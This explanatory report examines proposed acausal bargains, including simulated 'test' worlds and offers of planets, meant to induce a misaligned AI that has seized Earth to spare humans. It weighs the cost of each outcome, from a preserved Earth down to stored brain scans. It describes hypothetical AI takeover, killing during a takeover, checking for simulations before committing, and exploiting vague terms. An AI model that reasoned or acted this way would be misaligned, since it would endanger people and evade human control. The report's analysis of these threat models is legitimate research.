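# What an acausal bargain would secure for surviving humans

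## The proposed bargain and the question it leaves open

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. Since 2007, a few writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea to a scenario in which a misaligned AI (one whose goals are not those its makers intended) takes control of Earth and has no reason of its own to keep people alive. They suggest that civilizations elsewhere, including versions of ours that succeeded with AI, might give it a reason by setting aside resources for AIs that spare their humans. An AI that could predict this offer might accept it.

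Sparing humanity would probably take very little of such an AI's resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky still expects the AI to leave no gap. He compares asking for one to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18, which Arnault would refuse. Someone would still have to compensate the AI for even this small loss, and the acausal bargain is a proposal about who that might be.

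### One trade across two branches

A branch is one way history can go. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett originated, all branches are real. Anyone who rejects that interpretation can treat branches as possibilities that each have a probability, and most of the argument still holds.

The proposed bargain involves two branches that diverge before anyone builds a powerful AI. In the first, humans keep control of their AI and settle a large part of the reachable universe. In the second, an AI takes over, and its goal is to make paperclips, the field's stock example of an aim that is neither friendly nor hostile to people. No signal can pass between the two branches.

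Each side nonetheless holds something that the other values more. The humans in the first branch own so many planets that they would hardly miss ten, and many of them would care a great deal about the people in the second branch. The AI values every planet alike, since each yields about the same number of paperclips, and it does not mind which branch the paperclips are in. So the humans turn ten of their planets into paperclips, and the AI leaves Earth to its inhabitants. The figure of ten planets comes from Dávid Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), the most detailed statement of the proposal and the source of much of the later discussion. Matolcsi acknowledges that the number is made up.

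Whether the AI comes out ahead depends on how much weight the first branch carries. Call that weight *w*, and give the second branch the remainder, 1 − *w*. The AI gains if

10 × *w* > 1 × (1 − *w*).

If *w* is one in five, it expects to gain two planets and lose 0.8. An offer of ten planets is good enough for any *w* above one in eleven, and the humans can make up for a lower *w* by offering more.

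The humans in the first branch give up ten planets to save one, which makes sense only if the ten-thousandth planet adds much less to their world than Earth adds to the other. Matolcsi concedes that a total utilitarian, who adds up the good done on each planet without discounting it when people already have many planets, will think this a bad deal. The trade needs only some people in the first branch who hold a different moral view and have planets to give.

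The bargain leaves open why either party would keep its side, when neither can check on the other or punish it. LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, a reference article on the forum where much of this debate takes place, traces the answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This changes when each player can predict the other well, because a good predictor will expect defection from a player who plans to back out at the last moment. In the two-branch case, the humans make paperclips only for AIs that they predict would spare people, so they make none for an AI disposed to collect the paperclips and take Earth as well.

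The word "only" is important there, as Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, stresses in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), the main attack on hopes of this kind. An agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it should defect, because the rock will cooperate regardless. Humans who paid every AI they could imagine, without finding out which ones would really have spared anybody, would be like the rock. So the payers (whoever offers resources in their own branch or region in return for humans being spared elsewhere) must be able to tell the AIs apart.

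Soares also doubts that *w* is anything like the odds that people usually quote. In comments that Matolcsi reproduces, Soares points out that a 20 percent chance of success may only express ignorance about an outcome that is the same in nearly all branches, so it does not imply that humans succeed in 20 percent of them. If success required 75 quantum coin flips to land the right way, its weight would be 2⁻⁷⁵, about one in 4 × 10²², and the survivors would struggle to secure a single star for the losers even by trading all the matter they owned.

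Matolcsi replies that the branches don't have to split today. A civilization that split from ours 200 years ago would also work, provided it resembles ours enough for somebody in it to think of the same offer. That seems right, but it changes who the benefactors are. They would be different people rather than luckier versions of us, and they may care less about our Earth.

### The version with test simulations

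A pure trade of this kind works only if the AI cares about paperclips in a branch it will never see and treats its own choice as something strangers can predict. Matolcsi recasts the arrangement so that an AI less interested in decision theory might still take part.

The humans who succeeded begin by running many simulated worlds, each containing a society on the verge of building powerful AI. Matolcsi expects ordinary computer simulations to be convincing enough. The fallback is real planets under a false sky, monitored by tiny robots. In these worlds, called test simulations, a misaligned AI takes over, and the successful humans observe how it treats the humans around it.

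To pass, the AI must secure its position and prevent the building of rival AIs without otherwise harming people. It must then rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them, and it must do this before it makes itself intelligent enough to work out whether its world is a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it planets in their own world. If it attacks people, or starts looking for signs of a simulation before rewriting its code, they stop it, and it can then expect at most a server to run on.

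An AI that takes over in base reality, meaning a world that is not a simulation run by someone else, sees the same things an AI in a test would see. It can work out that successful civilizations may run many such tests, and it can't reliably rule out being in one. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gets ten if its world is a test.

The number of tests can offset a low chance of success. Suppose the branch where humans succeed has a weight of only one in a hundred, and the humans there run a thousand tests. Tests then outnumber real takeovers by about ten to one when counted by weight, so an AI that has just seized power should think it is probably in a test. Matolcsi admits that this kind of counting becomes murky if the universe is infinite.

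An AI that simply adds up expected paperclips would be swayed exactly as much by one test with a prize of ten thousand planets as by a thousand tests with ten planets each. The condition for accepting is the same inequality as before, with the total payment in place of the ten planets. Matolcsi grants this in the comments but gives a practical reason for running many tests anyway, which is that the first AI to take over may not reason this way. It might dismiss deals with invisible partners and still act on the simple thought that it is probably being watched.

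Tests also help payers learn what a misaligned AI wants, which is difficult in the pure form. Such an AI could have many different goals, and Soares observes that survivors in one branch would struggle to guess whether the AI in another wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Payers who run a test can ask the simulated AI what it wants. If they draw their simulated AIs from roughly the range that human developers might have built, an AI with any given goal can expect that goal to receive its share of the payments.

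As a real AI spreads through space, it will grow more confident that nobody would bother to simulate so large a world. This need not undo the arrangement, because if all has gone to plan, the AI's code will already include the commitment to leave people alone.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which gave people a reason to take seriously the idea that their world might be a simulation. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* dates the argument to a 2003 paper. In 2007, Rolf Nelson promised on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that if a friendly AI ever came about, it would create a simulated copy of the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, and would switch the copy off if it destroyed humanity. On a blog whose entries include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson judged the chance of success small but not negligible,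 and noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar scheme in 2004 aimed at a human villain, Dr. Evil. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described the idea in a short box and named it "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists it with boxing and tripwires among methods of controlling an AI. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, returned to Nelson's promise and found its weak point, which is that a rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will ever have a friendly AI to call on, or that the friendly AI could model it. Soares raised objections in 2022, and Matolcsi answered them in September 2024.

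Nelson's earlier scheme relied on a threat. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would refuse to give in to threats, because giving in invites more of them. Matolcsi relies on a reward instead, and wants even an AI that fails the test to be better off for having existed.

### What the bargain leaves open

Many people who know the argument dispute that the trade would happen. Those meant to give up planets might prefer to use them for something else once they were safe, and nobody alive today can force them to keep the bargain. The AI might be able to tell when it is being tested, find too many possible simulators with conflicting wishes, or ignore partners it has never met. One commenter on Matolcsi's post adds that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self.

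Estimates vary accordingly. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates a chance of perhaps 85 percent that a misaligned AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, counting its own preferences and every kind of trade. A reader who replied to the notes gave one kind of trade, with humans in other branches, a chance of about 1 percent. No experiment bears on the difference, and both figures are best read as intuitions.

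From here on, this report assumes that the trade succeeds, meaning that the AI's trading partners exist, the AI predicts them correctly, and it accepts their offer. Even then, it is unsettled what the humans receive, because "humans are kept alive" can describe very different futures.

The AI might build its factories on Mars and leave people free to continue ordinary life on Earth, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out. Or it might use the whole planet for industry, boil the oceans, and keep people in a shelter. Redwood Research mentions this second possibility and warns that a very small motive to keep humans alive would not necessarily prevent it.

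The AI might also preserve people without their bodies. It could scan their brains in enough detail to recreate their minds, then run the scans on a computer as uploads, who would think, talk and perhaps remember Earth. Or it could store the scans without running them, so that nobody experienced anything, in case a buyer turned up. Soares imagines aliens at the edge of the AI's territory buying them.

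An AI could describe any of these outcomes as keeping its side of the bargain. Which of them would the payers actually get?

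## What payers would ask for, and how an AI would learn it

What humans would get depends first on what the payers want. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gives the fullest list of wants, with prices. He describes the behaviour he would reward if he lived to be one of the humans who succeeded, and what he would pay for several outcomes that fall short of it.

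### Matolcsi's terms and prices

To meet the core terms and pass a test simulation, an AI must prevent rival AIs, otherwise leave people unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them. The new code must also commit the AI to letting people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out with a new technology. The AI may use the rest of the universe.

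Matolcsi's request is deliberately modest. He wants the next generation to grow up, have children of their own and go on improving Earth by their own efforts. He does not ask the AI to make their lives as good as possible, because total utilitarians would not join in the offer. It would come from people acting on a more ordinary part of their morality. They don't want an AI to kill their friends and their friends' children, but that concern doesn't involve strong views about ideal lives.

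The prices below are in planets that the payers would hand over in their own branch.

| What the AI does | What Matolcsi would pay |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alone on the terms above | 10 planets |
| Kills some people while taking over, then leaves the rest alone | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to the number killed |
| Permanently leaves at least some human population alive and free | 2 planets |
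| Kills everyone physically, but saves their minds and runs them as uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of physical people |
| Also improves Earth in ways that the payers approve and the inhabitants don't really oppose | 10 planets more |

Matolcsi's examples of improvements include ending the suffering of animals without bothering people much, and running a pleasant simulated afterlife for those who consent. He warns the AI that he would judge such projects conservatively, largely deferring to what people in 2024 would have accepted. He would also give the AI its new planets only on the condition that it not use them to torture anyone.

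The other numbers are placeholders, like the original ten planets. Matolcsi expects the real payers to know far more about what an AI gives up by sparing Earth, and to offer much more than that. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in the comments on the post that the right scale is between a billionth and a ten-millionth of all resources. With about 10²² stars within reach, even a billionth is ten trillion stars.

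The relative sizes of the payments are more informative, and they have some odd consequences. Earth has about eight billion people, so a strictly proportional deduction reduces the AI's payment by one planet for every 800 million deaths. Once four fifths of humanity is dead, the payment has fallen to two planets. Killing more people doesn't reduce it further as long as some survive, because Matolcsi would pay two planets for any surviving free population.

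Two planets may also be too little to secure what the payers want. If, as before, the payers' branch has a weight of one in five, two planets there are worth 0.4 to the AI, while each planet it gives up in its own branch counts as 0.8. It would therefore accept the bargain only if it had to give up less than half a planet. Leaving the whole of Earth to a few survivors would exceed that limit, while running uploads would fall well within it, although Matolcsi suggests two planets for either.

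Matolcsi concedes that the deduction would also do little to restrain an AI during the takeover itself. To an AI competing for control of the whole universe, losing a few planets' worth of payment would matter far less than improving its chance of winning. He thinks the AI would have no reason to drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea, but that the bargain would not stop it from using them on the United States if that helped. The terms mainly protect people who are still alive once the AI considers its control secure.

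Other payers might ask for a share of the AI's resources instead of a planet. Turchin asks that the AI devote a millionth of what it controls to behaving as a benevolent AI would. For an AI that controls a galaxy, that share is the energy of about 100,000 stars. To make the bargain, an AI has to guess which of these requests, or what mixture of them, the payers would make.

### How an AI could learn terms that nobody sends it

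No payer can send the AI a message, so the AI has to infer the offer. It would work out who might care how a takeover on Earth turns out, then what they would be willing to reward, and then which of its options would earn the most.

The AI would have plenty of material for answering the second question. It would have read most of what humans have written and dealt with a great many people. Matolcsi points out that developers already train AI systems by rewarding the responses that people rate highly, so such a system has long practice in predicting what human judges like. After a takeover it would face a similar task with judges it had never met. He says he published the post mainly to give a future AI evidence about those judges. Turchin wrote an article for the same purpose and addressed it directly to the AI. He assumes that an AI interested in improving itself will read the literature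 on AI well before unrelated subjects such as the biology of flowers.

Such texts are weaker than offers because they bind nobody. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, a reader called Buck advised against any firm promise, since acausal trade may hold dangers that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi then softened his promise. He said that if humanity wins and he is there to see it, he will remember how frightening the time before was. Unless some unknown objection has come up, he will then argue for a scheme of this kind and put a significant part of his own resources into it. The list of requests is therefore best read as a sample of what one person wanted in 2024, from which the AI would have to extrapolate to payers who might live a million years later.

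Rolf Nelson, whose 2007 promise began this line of thought, avoided specifying terms. Turchin reports that Nelson promised to ask a friendly AI, if one exists by 2050, which promise made in 2007 would have worked best on a rogue AI, and then to act as though he had made that one. The rogue AI would therefore have to work out what a friendly AI that does not exist in its branch would have answered.

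The first step, guessing who the payers are, is the shakiest. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares asks why simulators should reward an AI for kindness to humans in particular, when they might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals well or for filling the universe with corkscrews.

Matolcsi himself raised the same difficulty in a comment on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post which proposes that future humans simulate many kinds of powerful beings and reward those that treat weaker ones kindly. He asked how an AI could know that its simulators are humans who care about humans, rather than octopuses who care about octopuses or creatures made of crystal who dislike seeing rocks broken. The post's author answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since there are enough stars for everyone. Matolcsi objected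 that it is unclear what counts as an agent, or even as existing, and that if the AI defines both loosely enough, there is no longer room for everyone.

His own tentative answer is that traders who cannot talk should start with the partners each would most naturally expect the other to pick. He suggests the winners in branches that split from ours around the day ChatGPT came out, which include various groups of humans and misaligned AIs. After settling those trades, they could look further back in history for stranger partners.

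This works only if the AI has a reason to start with humans, and one commenter on Matolcsi's post saw none. The commenter argued that if relatives of the crocodile had a 20 percent chance, starting from the Triassic, of eventually building a friendly AI, then crocodile-descended payers would control far more branches than human ones, and the AI should be finding out what they like. Matolcsi's reply to a similar point about crows seems the better argument. Some humans in a successful branch would remember fearing that an AI would kill their families and wishing for a bargain of this kind, whereas no crow fifty million years ago wished for one. The AI can also read what humans wrote, but it would have to invent the crocodiles' wishes. This makes human payers' terms much easier to find, though it doesn't prove that human payers outnumber the others.

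### The objection that nobody can say what humans want

Soares argues that even if the AI correctly concludes that its payers are human, a serious problem remains, because nobody knows how to specify human wants precisely enough to bargain for them.

Soares imagines a person who holds an AI captive and offers to release it if it will turn half the universe into diamonds, which stand in for whatever people really value. The AI asks what a diamond is. The person says it is carbon atoms, each bonded to four others in a tetrahedral pattern, and the AI replies that this still leaves a great deal to settle. The person then suggests that the AI make them more intelligent and ask again later, but that requires explaining how to make someone more intelligent without changing what they value. A short English phrase may have no short equivalent in the AI's own way of representing the world. Many other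 concepts are close to the intended one and easy to mistake for it, but worth nothing to people. Soares's example of a bad outcome is half a universe of vaguely human-shaped piles of paperclips.

Giving the AI examples would not necessarily help. If its developers labelled many cases as good or bad, they would make mistakes, including labelling as good some things that only looked good. An AI that studied the labels carefully would notice that "what these people call good" fits them better than "good" does, and would pursue the former. Soares concludes that a bargain for good things requires a full solution to outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goal. Anyone able to solve that could build a friendly AI and would not need to bargain with an unfriendly one.

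Matolcsi replies that he is asking for something plain. He agrees that the best possible future may be impossible to define, but he isn't bargaining for it. He also says that working out what would satisfy people like him is a normal prediction problem for the AI, and not an especially hard one.

The replies are strong because Soares and Matolcsi have different situations in mind. Soares's captor must look inside the AI before releasing it and confirm that its promise contains exactly the right concept. Matolcsi's payers look at what has happened to the people. They can rely on the AI to translate "leave them alone" into its own internal language, since it loses planets if it translates badly.

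The difference also settles an exchange in the comments on Soares's post. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would know what people had intended by their labels, probably better than they did. Another answered that the issue was what the labels pointed to, whatever people had meant by them. The second commenter is right about an AI that gets its goals from the labels, because understanding what people meant would give it no reason to care. An AI working for payment only needs to understand what people meant, since it would act on that to get paid.

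Two difficulties remain. The first is that an AI in this position aims for what the payers would reward, which may differ from what they would want if they saw everything. The AI would still earn ten planets for an outcome that looks good on inspection but is bad for people. Matolcsi relies on the payers' own advanced AIs to keep this gap small.

The other concerns practice. An AI in training repeatedly makes a guess, finds out how people rated it and adjusts. But an AI that has taken over Earth must choose its policy towards humans before any payer has reacted to anything it has done. If its world is real, no payer will ever tell it that it misread them. Matolcsi admits that the lack of contact makes the prediction harder. The AI could often get it wrong even if it is the same kind of problem the AI solved in training.

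### What "leave people alone" does not settle

The more the plain request leaves open, the more a wrong guess would matter. The request sounds complete because readers fill in the ordinary case without noticing, but an AI that has to apply it for a billion years will meet many cases that aren't ordinary.

It is unclear who counts as human. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the AI is to protect it for more than three thousand times as long. A billion years ago our ancestors were microscopic. If people's distant descendants come to differ from us as much as we differ from those ancestors, the AI must decide whether its commitment still covers them. Harder cases could come up within a century, such as embryos in storage, people who have replaced much of their brain with electronics, and children whose parents have redesigned them. A bargain to leave "some human population" alive also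 doesn't specify how many people must survive, and fifty would count as a population.

Harm is no easier to define. A violent takeover could destroy power stations, ports and fertilizer plants, and if the AI then stood back, hundreds of millions of people might starve without the AI attacking any of them directly. Such an AI could also probably cure most diseases using a negligible share of its resources. If it let people die of cancer, it would be leaving them alone, but many would say it was also harming them. The same conflict arises with war. Matolcsi wants the AI to intervene only against threats to humanity's survival, so it could let a war kill two billion people and still comply with the wording.

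People are also to live freely "on Earth", which suggests that they may not leave. They may not build a rival AI either, and it is hard to say how far that ban extends. It might cover advanced computer chips, then research that could lead to them, then private conversations in which someone might be planning such research. Matolcsi asks for the minimum of interference, but the minimum depends on how much risk the AI will tolerate over a billion years. In that time, a danger with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year would be expected to happen a thousand times. To have a fair chance of avoiding disaster for the whole period, the AI would have to hold the yearly risk below about one in a billion. Even the minimum interference needed to do that could feel like living under very thorough policing.

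Even generous terms could harm people. Soares worries that nonhuman buyers might ask the AI to give each person "freedom and a wish-budget", and that many people would not survive having their wishes granted.

Much of this is compatible with Matolcsi's main wish, that people not die. An AI that got every one of these questions wrong but had no goal of killing anyone might still leave billions alive. Soares's objection is stronger for larger requests. It applies fully to the extra ten planets for improving Earth, because nobody can recognize an improvement without some view of what is good. Matolcsi limits this problem by asking that both the payers and the inhabitants agree, but much then depends on what counts as agreement by the inhabitants.

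### How contracts cope with gaps

People often write agreements with gaps, and economists and lawyers have studied how they manage. A complete contract, as *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) defines it, would align one party's behaviour with the other's objectives in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because nobody can list all the states. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares a developer who gives an AI a reward for some behaviour to an employer whose contract omits most of what the employer cares about.

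Human contracts work even though they are incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. Someone who hires a builder to widen a doorway doesn't write down that the builder must not leave the house open to the street overnight. In a dispute, a court would read that term into the agreement because any reasonable builder would have understood it or because the trade has always worked that way. Builders know this, so the dispute seldom arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers work out how to build AI that can likewise use law and custom to fill in what an instruction leaves out.

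The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, who developed much of the theory of incomplete contracts, studied what happens when a contract leaves a question open and nothing outside it supplies an answer. The parties may renegotiate. If they don't reach a new agreement, the asset's owner decides, and much of the point of owning something is the right to decide matters that the contract doesn't mention.

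On this view, the humans' position is poor, because after a takeover the AI controls everything, including Earth, and decides whatever the terms leave open. The payers can reveal themselves and renegotiate with the AI only in a test simulation, not in base reality. Matolcsi imagines an AI that loves hunting foxes. He would offer it thirty planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes that feel nothing.

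Several things could still partly replace courts and custom. The AI would know human custom thoroughly, and could predict what an ordinary person would take "leave people alone" to mean in most situations. It could also ask the people it was sparing. The payers resemble a court, in that the AI acts on its forecast of how they would rule. But the AI has no earlier rulings from them to consult, as a builder does with real courts.

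The size of the payment may help most. With the same ten planets and weight of one in five, a kindness that makes the payers one percentage point more likely to approve is worth 0.01 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.02 planets to the AI. Resources spent in the AI's own branch count at 0.8, so it should be willing to spend up to 0.025 of a planet to remove that one point of doubt. That much would build and run a lot of hospitals. When the generous reading of a term takes few resources, as with medicine or rebuilding the power grid, an AI that is unsure what the payers meant has good reason to adopt it.

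The same calculation goes against people when the generous reading would require the AI to give up a lot. If it let them settle other planets, or carry on research that might produce a rival, it could lose much more than it would expect to lose by refusing. So where the terms are unclear, people could probably expect comfort more confidently than power. This depends on the payers offering well above the least the AI would accept. An AI that was only just willing to accept would read every term as narrowly as it dared.

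### Asking for the whole future

Matolcsi also describes a much more ambitious request, only for certain AIs. A paperclip maximizer would never give up the universe, because nobody could offer it anything it values more. But an AI with limited goals might want only to survive, to protect its reward signal, or to finish one large but finite task. Such an AI has little use for most of the universe and might give it up.

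Payers would ask an AI like this to build a successor and hand power to it. The successor would be aligned with humanity, except for a built-in rule that it must protect the old AI and leave it room to finish its task. Matolcsi defines the rewards as chances of survival. An AI that hands over power in a test is certain to survive. One that only spares people, under the ordinary terms, has a 50 percent chance, and one that harms people needlessly has at most a 25 percent chance. He keeps the last figure above zero partly so that the offer does not become a threat.

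If only AIs that seized power could earn a reward, an AI would do better to rebel than to let its developers correct its goals. To avoid encouraging rebellion, the payers would also reward a capable AI if they saw it choose not to scheme and let humans retrain it. They would save a copy from before its goals changed, revive the copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that seized power.

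For an AI that cares only about surviving, the offer looks attractive at first. Let *q* be the chance that it is in a test, and *d* the extra risk of destruction it runs in the real world by trusting its safety to a successor. Compared with sparing people and keeping power, handing power to a successor raises its chance of survival by *q*/2 and lowers it by *d* × (1 − *q*). If *q* is one in ten, it should hand over power as long as *d* is no more than about 5.6 percentage points. A well-made successor might add much less risk than that.

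But humans are not the only ones who could make such an offer. An AI that will surrender a universe for better odds in a simulation will surrender it to anybody who runs enough simulations. Greenblatt argued that other civilizations would exploit the same weakness, and that competition would force them to offer more until nobody could get the AI's resources for next to nothing. In the terms used above, a rival that ran more tests than the humans and demanded a successor loyal to itself would outbid them.

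The strongest rival might be the AI itself. Matolcsi noted in the original post that the AI could keep the universe, use it to run many simulations of its own early life, and grant survival to every copy that did the same. In the comments he agreed that the plan would probably fail, because others can make similar offers and an AI would, on most accounts of its values, be ill-advised to give everything to humans.

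The handover also makes Soares's objection fully relevant again. Matolcsi says he has no clear definition of a human-aligned AI, and trusts the AI in power to work out what the payers would mean by one. If that AI misunderstands "leave people alone", people may end up under a stricter guard than anyone intended. If it misunderstands "aligned with humanity", the successor it builds will run everything outside the old AI's small preserve according to that mistake.

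Matolcsi has not given up completely, and still doesn't think it extremely unlikely that the idea would work on the first AI to take over. If that AI kept its power anyway, it could still accept the ordinary terms. Sparing people would take very little of its resources, and in a test run by humans, it would raise the AI's chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent.

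## The cheapest ways to keep humans alive

An AI that wanted the planets offered in the bargain would look for the outcome that earned them while requiring it to give up the least. Leaving people alone on a living Earth would probably require it to give up the most of any outcome that would count. Writers on the bargain have suggested at least four others, including two in which people no longer have bodies.

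### Five outcomes, from the most expensive down

Matolcsi asks for Earth itself. The oceans, forests and animals survive along with the people, and the AI builds its industry somewhere else.

A shelter would keep people alive without preserving Earth. Greenblatt ranks this as less demanding than preserving Earth in Redwood Research's notes on deaths from an AI takeover. Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that human bodies use 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food and cooling the shelter would take much more energy, but still not enough to be much of an obstacle.

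A commenter on Matolcsi's post proposes moving everyone to a space station with a mass of about a trillion tons. That allows 125 tons for each person and uses less than a fifth of a billionth of Earth's mass. The AI could then take Earth apart. A few thousand years later it would turn another planet into a new Earth, and in the meantime it would offer people happiness and immortality as compensation. It is unclear whether a station would take fewer resources than a shelter. A station would free all of Earth for industry, but the AI would have to build it early, when it had the fewest resources to spare.

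Uploads need no living bodies. Matolcsi would accept them but would give less in return. Greenblatt finds uploading more plausible if people would consent to it, at least after thinking it over.

Storing the scans without running them uses even fewer resources. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post expects something close to this, with quick brain scans and a revival a few years later. The commenter would be surprised if the AI left the present population alive. A comment on Yudkowsky's article quotes an earlier remark of his about people being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later. If no buyer appeared, they might never be revived.

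### Why delay costs more than land or sunlight

People who discuss what an AI would lose by sparing Earth often start with sunlight. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is Earth's share of the Sun's output, and the Sun is only one of about 10²² stars within reach. An AI that expected to settle all of them would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻³² of its eventual energy by leaving Earth its light. A commenter on Matolcsi's post points out that the AI would have no use for that light until it had built collectors around most of the Sun. The loss of the planet's material would be similarly trivial.

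The AI would lose far more by waiting one second to expand into space than by giving up Earth, or even the whole solar system. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep crossing the cosmic event horizon, beyond which nothing that leaves here can ever arrive. Matolcsi reports calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. With a hundred billion stars to a galaxy, the AI loses nearly 10,000 stars for every second it waits.

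Sparing Earth would delay the AI because its first factories would be there. The fastest way to build and launch space probes might be to turn the whole planet into an industrial base. Nearly all the energy that factories use ends up as heat, and once they used as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, the surface would be far too hot for people. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to stop expanding industry there well before that point and continue somewhere else, and Matolcsi suggests Mars.

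Keeping Earth habitable need not delay the AI much. If its industry doubles every month, halving the base it expands from loses it one month. Cutting the base to a tenth loses it a little over three months, the time tenfold growth takes. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow the expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He gives no calculation, and the delay depends heavily on how fast such an industry could grow, which nobody knows.

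At Ord's rate, the AI would lose about a sixtieth of a billionth of the reachable universe by delaying a month, and a fifth of a billionth by delaying a year. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth, a limit the AI would reach only after waiting five years.

Rival aliens would use up most of this room. If they are expanding toward us, they take more of the space between us each year the AI waits. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if aliens were more common, some would already have taken Earth. He concludes that by waiting a year, the AI loses at most one part in a hundred million of the space it could otherwise take.

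A simple case gives about the same answer. Suppose the AI and its neighbours start 100 million light years apart, set out at the same moment, and travel at almost the speed of light. They meet halfway. If the AI leaves a year late, the meeting point moves half a light year towards Earth, and the AI covers one part in a hundred million less distance. With neighbours on every side, it loses about three times that share of its volume. Matolcsi's "at most" is a little optimistic, but his figure is of the right order of magnitude. His figure is fifty times Ord's, and at Matolcsi's rate the AI loses a billionth of its volume if it is delayed by only five weeks. Greenblatt's estimate then holds only if the AI can work around Earth very quickly.

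Waiting could also be dangerous. One commenter argues that in each year the AI delays spreading into space, someone could build a hostile AI, an asteroid could strike, or something else could disempower it. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is an expected loss 5,000 times as large as the loss of the galaxies that slip out of reach in a year. Matolcsi's terms allow the AI to deal with rivals first, which should remove the largest of these dangers, but even a very small remaining risk would make the expected loss from sparing Earth larger than any of the figures above.

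However, sparing Earth might not slow the AI down. Matolcsi points out that a sensible AI would have a lot to think about before launching probes it might never be able to recall. It would need to be sure that its successors would keep its goals, and it might want to settle its questions about simulations and acausal trade. This thinking could take longer than building an industry on Mars.

### What each outcome would cost

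The estimates for Earth and uploads in this table are Greenblatt's, from Redwood Research's notes. The last column converts them into the delay that would make the AI lose the same amount at Ord's rate.

| Outcome | Cost, as a share of reachable resources | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth preserved with its biosphere | Probably under 10⁻⁹ | Under 5 years |
| Humans in a shelter on a ruined Earth | Less than preserving Earth, more than uploads | Between 2 days and 5 years |
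| Space station, with a new Earth later | Uncertain, but the new planet adds only about 10⁻²² | Uncertain |
| Running uploads | About 10⁻¹², possibly less | About 2 days |
| Scans in cold storage | Slightly less than running uploads | About 2 days |

These estimates are guesses about technology that doesn't exist, and the order is more reliable than the numbers. Even the order depends on whether the AI can scan eight billion brains soon after it takes over. Otherwise, it would have to keep the bodies alive, or at least preserve the brains, until it could scan them.

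The last two rows differ very little in the resources they require. A commenter on Matolcsi's post separates the resources needed to save people from those needed to run them afterwards, and puts the second far below 10⁻²⁵ of the universe. Even 10⁻²⁵ is only about a thousandth of what one star provides. Most of the resources an AI would use on uploads therefore go into scanning people before its industry kills them. Once it has the scans, it saves almost nothing by storing them instead of running them.

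A new Earth would take few resources for the same reason. The AI would build it long after the rush to expand was over, so it would give up only one planet among those of some 10²² stars. Preserving the original Earth could take up to ten trillion times as many resources, because the AI would have to work around it at the start of the expansion.

### How much extra the payers would have to offer

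An AI comparing these outcomes needs to know what it receives for each one as well as what it gives up. Let *P* be the share of reachable resources it receives for an outcome, and *c* the share it gives up to bring that outcome about. Let *s* be the weight of the situations in which it receives *P*, and *b* the weight of those in which it gives up *c*. In the two-branch trade, *s* is the weight of the branch that provides *P*, and *b* is the weight of the AI's own branch.

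If the AI values resources in strict proportion to their amount, an outcome is worth *sP* − *bc* to it. It prefers outcome *i* to outcome *j* when

*sP*ᵢ − *bc*ᵢ > *sP*ⱼ − *bc*ⱼ,

which rearranges to

*s*(*P*ᵢ − *P*ⱼ) > *b*(*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ).

The left side contains the premium, meaning the extra payment for the better outcome. The right side contains the extra cost of providing it.

In the simplest case, *s* equals *b*. Suppose that preserving Earth takes 10⁻⁹ of the available resources and running uploads takes 10⁻¹². Preserving Earth then takes 9.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ more, and the AI will do it only if the premium is larger than that.

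| Payment for Earth | Payment for uploads | Premium | What the AI delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | Uploads |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | Earth |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Uploads |

In the first row, the payers offer a hundred times what sparing Earth costs, but people still lose their bodies because the offer is the same for any kind of survival. The AI provides the cheapest kind and keeps the difference. In the second row, the payers offer less for uploads, so the AI spares Earth.

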